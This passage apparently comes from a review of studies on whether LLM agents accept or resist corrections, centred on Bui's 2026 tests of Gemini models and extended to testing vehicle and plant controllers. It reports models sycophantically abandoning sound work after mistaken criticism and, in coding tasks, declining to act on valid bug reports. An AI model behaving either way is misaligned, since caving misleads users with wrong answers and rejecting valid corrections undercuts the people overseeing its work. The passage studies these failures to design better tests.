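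*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested models with both mistaken and correct criticism. In one experiment, five of Google's Gemini models each reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 sound and five flawed. Each model then received mistaken criticism of the sound work and correct criticism of the flawed work. In some trials, the model first wrote down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each.

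| Method | Abandoned sound work | Fixed flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 12.0% | 92% |

Most of the difference came from when the model wrote its record. A model that wrote it after the criticism had usually begun to agree with the critic by the time it wrote. Under the costs used to compare agents A and B, writing the record first is better unless more than about half of all criticisms are correct. This estimate is rough because the gap between 96% and 92% is one trial out of 25.

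Telling a model to stand firm worked less well. As Bui strengthened this instruction in stages on difficult exam questions, the models resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones, as if the instruction had only raised their threshold for changing an answer. The effect could be severe in unfinished coding work, where Gemini 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports under two versions of such a rule. With a record of separate claims, it attempted a repair after all 11 valid reports.

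The models also missed valid corrections without any such instruction. In coding sessions that mixed true and false complaints, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 52% of the real faults. When it wrote a record only if it was unsure of its work, it fixed 74%. But Bui counted a fault as fixed only if the software then passed its tests, so the unfixed faults include some that the model tried to repair and got wrong. Only the faults it declined to work on could be evidence of rigidity, since the failed repairs reflect a lack of skill.

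Results differed sharply between models released within months of each other. Without a record, Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned all 15 sound reports, while the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned none. Argon still wrongly reversed about one in ten correct judgements when it reviewed code. Bui works at Google and tested only Gemini models, using simulated users whose mistaken complaints were mostly short and vague. The remedy therefore needs an independent test on other models.

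### Which studies observed a rejected correction

A study can show rigidity only if the agent receives evidence that should change its decision. The table gives each model's approximate release date, since the results may not hold for later models.

| Study | Models | Evidence against the decision | Rejected correction observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3, GPT-4o, o1-preview (2024–2025) | Opposing advice of stated accuracy | Yes, judged by what the model knew |
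| Barkett and colleagues | o4-mini (2025) | Bad financial results | Rarely alone, often between equal copies |
| *AGM-Bench* | Seven, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | New or withdrawn statements | Yes, over repeated revisions |
| Mehta and Datta | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | None introduced | No |
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b (2025) | None introduced | No |
| *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* | Mainly Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | None introduced | No |
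| Mao and colleagues | 14 models (2026) | False accusations only | No |
| Bui | Five Gemini models (2026) | Valid and mistaken criticism | Yes |

The studies marked "No" can still help in designing a test. For example, the work on Qwen3.6-27B shows when a correction would have to arrive. Restarting that agent at the measured point raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge had marked a mistake slightly lowered it. But restarting removes the old commitment, so the gain doesn't show whether the agent would have accepted a correction and carried on.

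### From a text test to a vehicle or plant

These percentages don't predict how a car or a chemical plant's controller will behave. A text test gives the agent a sentence that plainly contradicts it, whereas a controller first has to detect the contradiction in a stream of noisy readings. Uber's test vehicle discarded the woman's earlier positions at this stage, so testing how it responds to a clear objection would not have found the fault.

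The causes differ too. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that language models give way to opposing advice partly because training on human preferences has taught them to defer. The collision-avoidance units over Überlingen had no such training, and kept their advisories because of written rules about who could reverse them. Even in a car that uses a language model to plan its route, a separate, much faster program may control the brakes.

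Driving also differs from the latitude task in its time pressure and consequences. The model choosing a latitude had no deadline, and its answer did not affect the next question. A vehicle gets closer to an obstacle while it hesitates, and braking unnecessarily may cause a rear-end collision. A text agent can often ask for more evidence with little downside, but a car 30 m from a pedestrian doesn't have time to wait for it.

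The procedure applies to other cases better than the results do. In the braking example, where the vehicle travels at 20 m/s and needs 28.6 m to stop, a tester could vary the distance at which a hazard first becomes detectable.

| Hazard first detectable at | Longest delay that still prevents a collision |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.57 s |
| 45 m | 0.82 s |
| 35 m | 0.32 s |
| 25 m | None, but immediate braking cuts the impact to 7.1 m/s |

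Each trial needs a misleading counterpart, such as a reflection that produces the same first readings and then fades. The last row needs a score for reduced harm, because a vehicle that made no attempt to lessen the impact once it could no longer stop in time would pass a test that counted only avoided collisions. The tester should run most trials in simulation and repeat some on a closed track with real sensors and brakes, because the simulation may leave out delays and correlated errors.

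The simulation also has to model the physics correctly. An operator or automatic controller that cut the water injection because the water level was high would have passed a revision test on the faulty simulator that Babcock & Wilcox used before the Three Mile Island accident.
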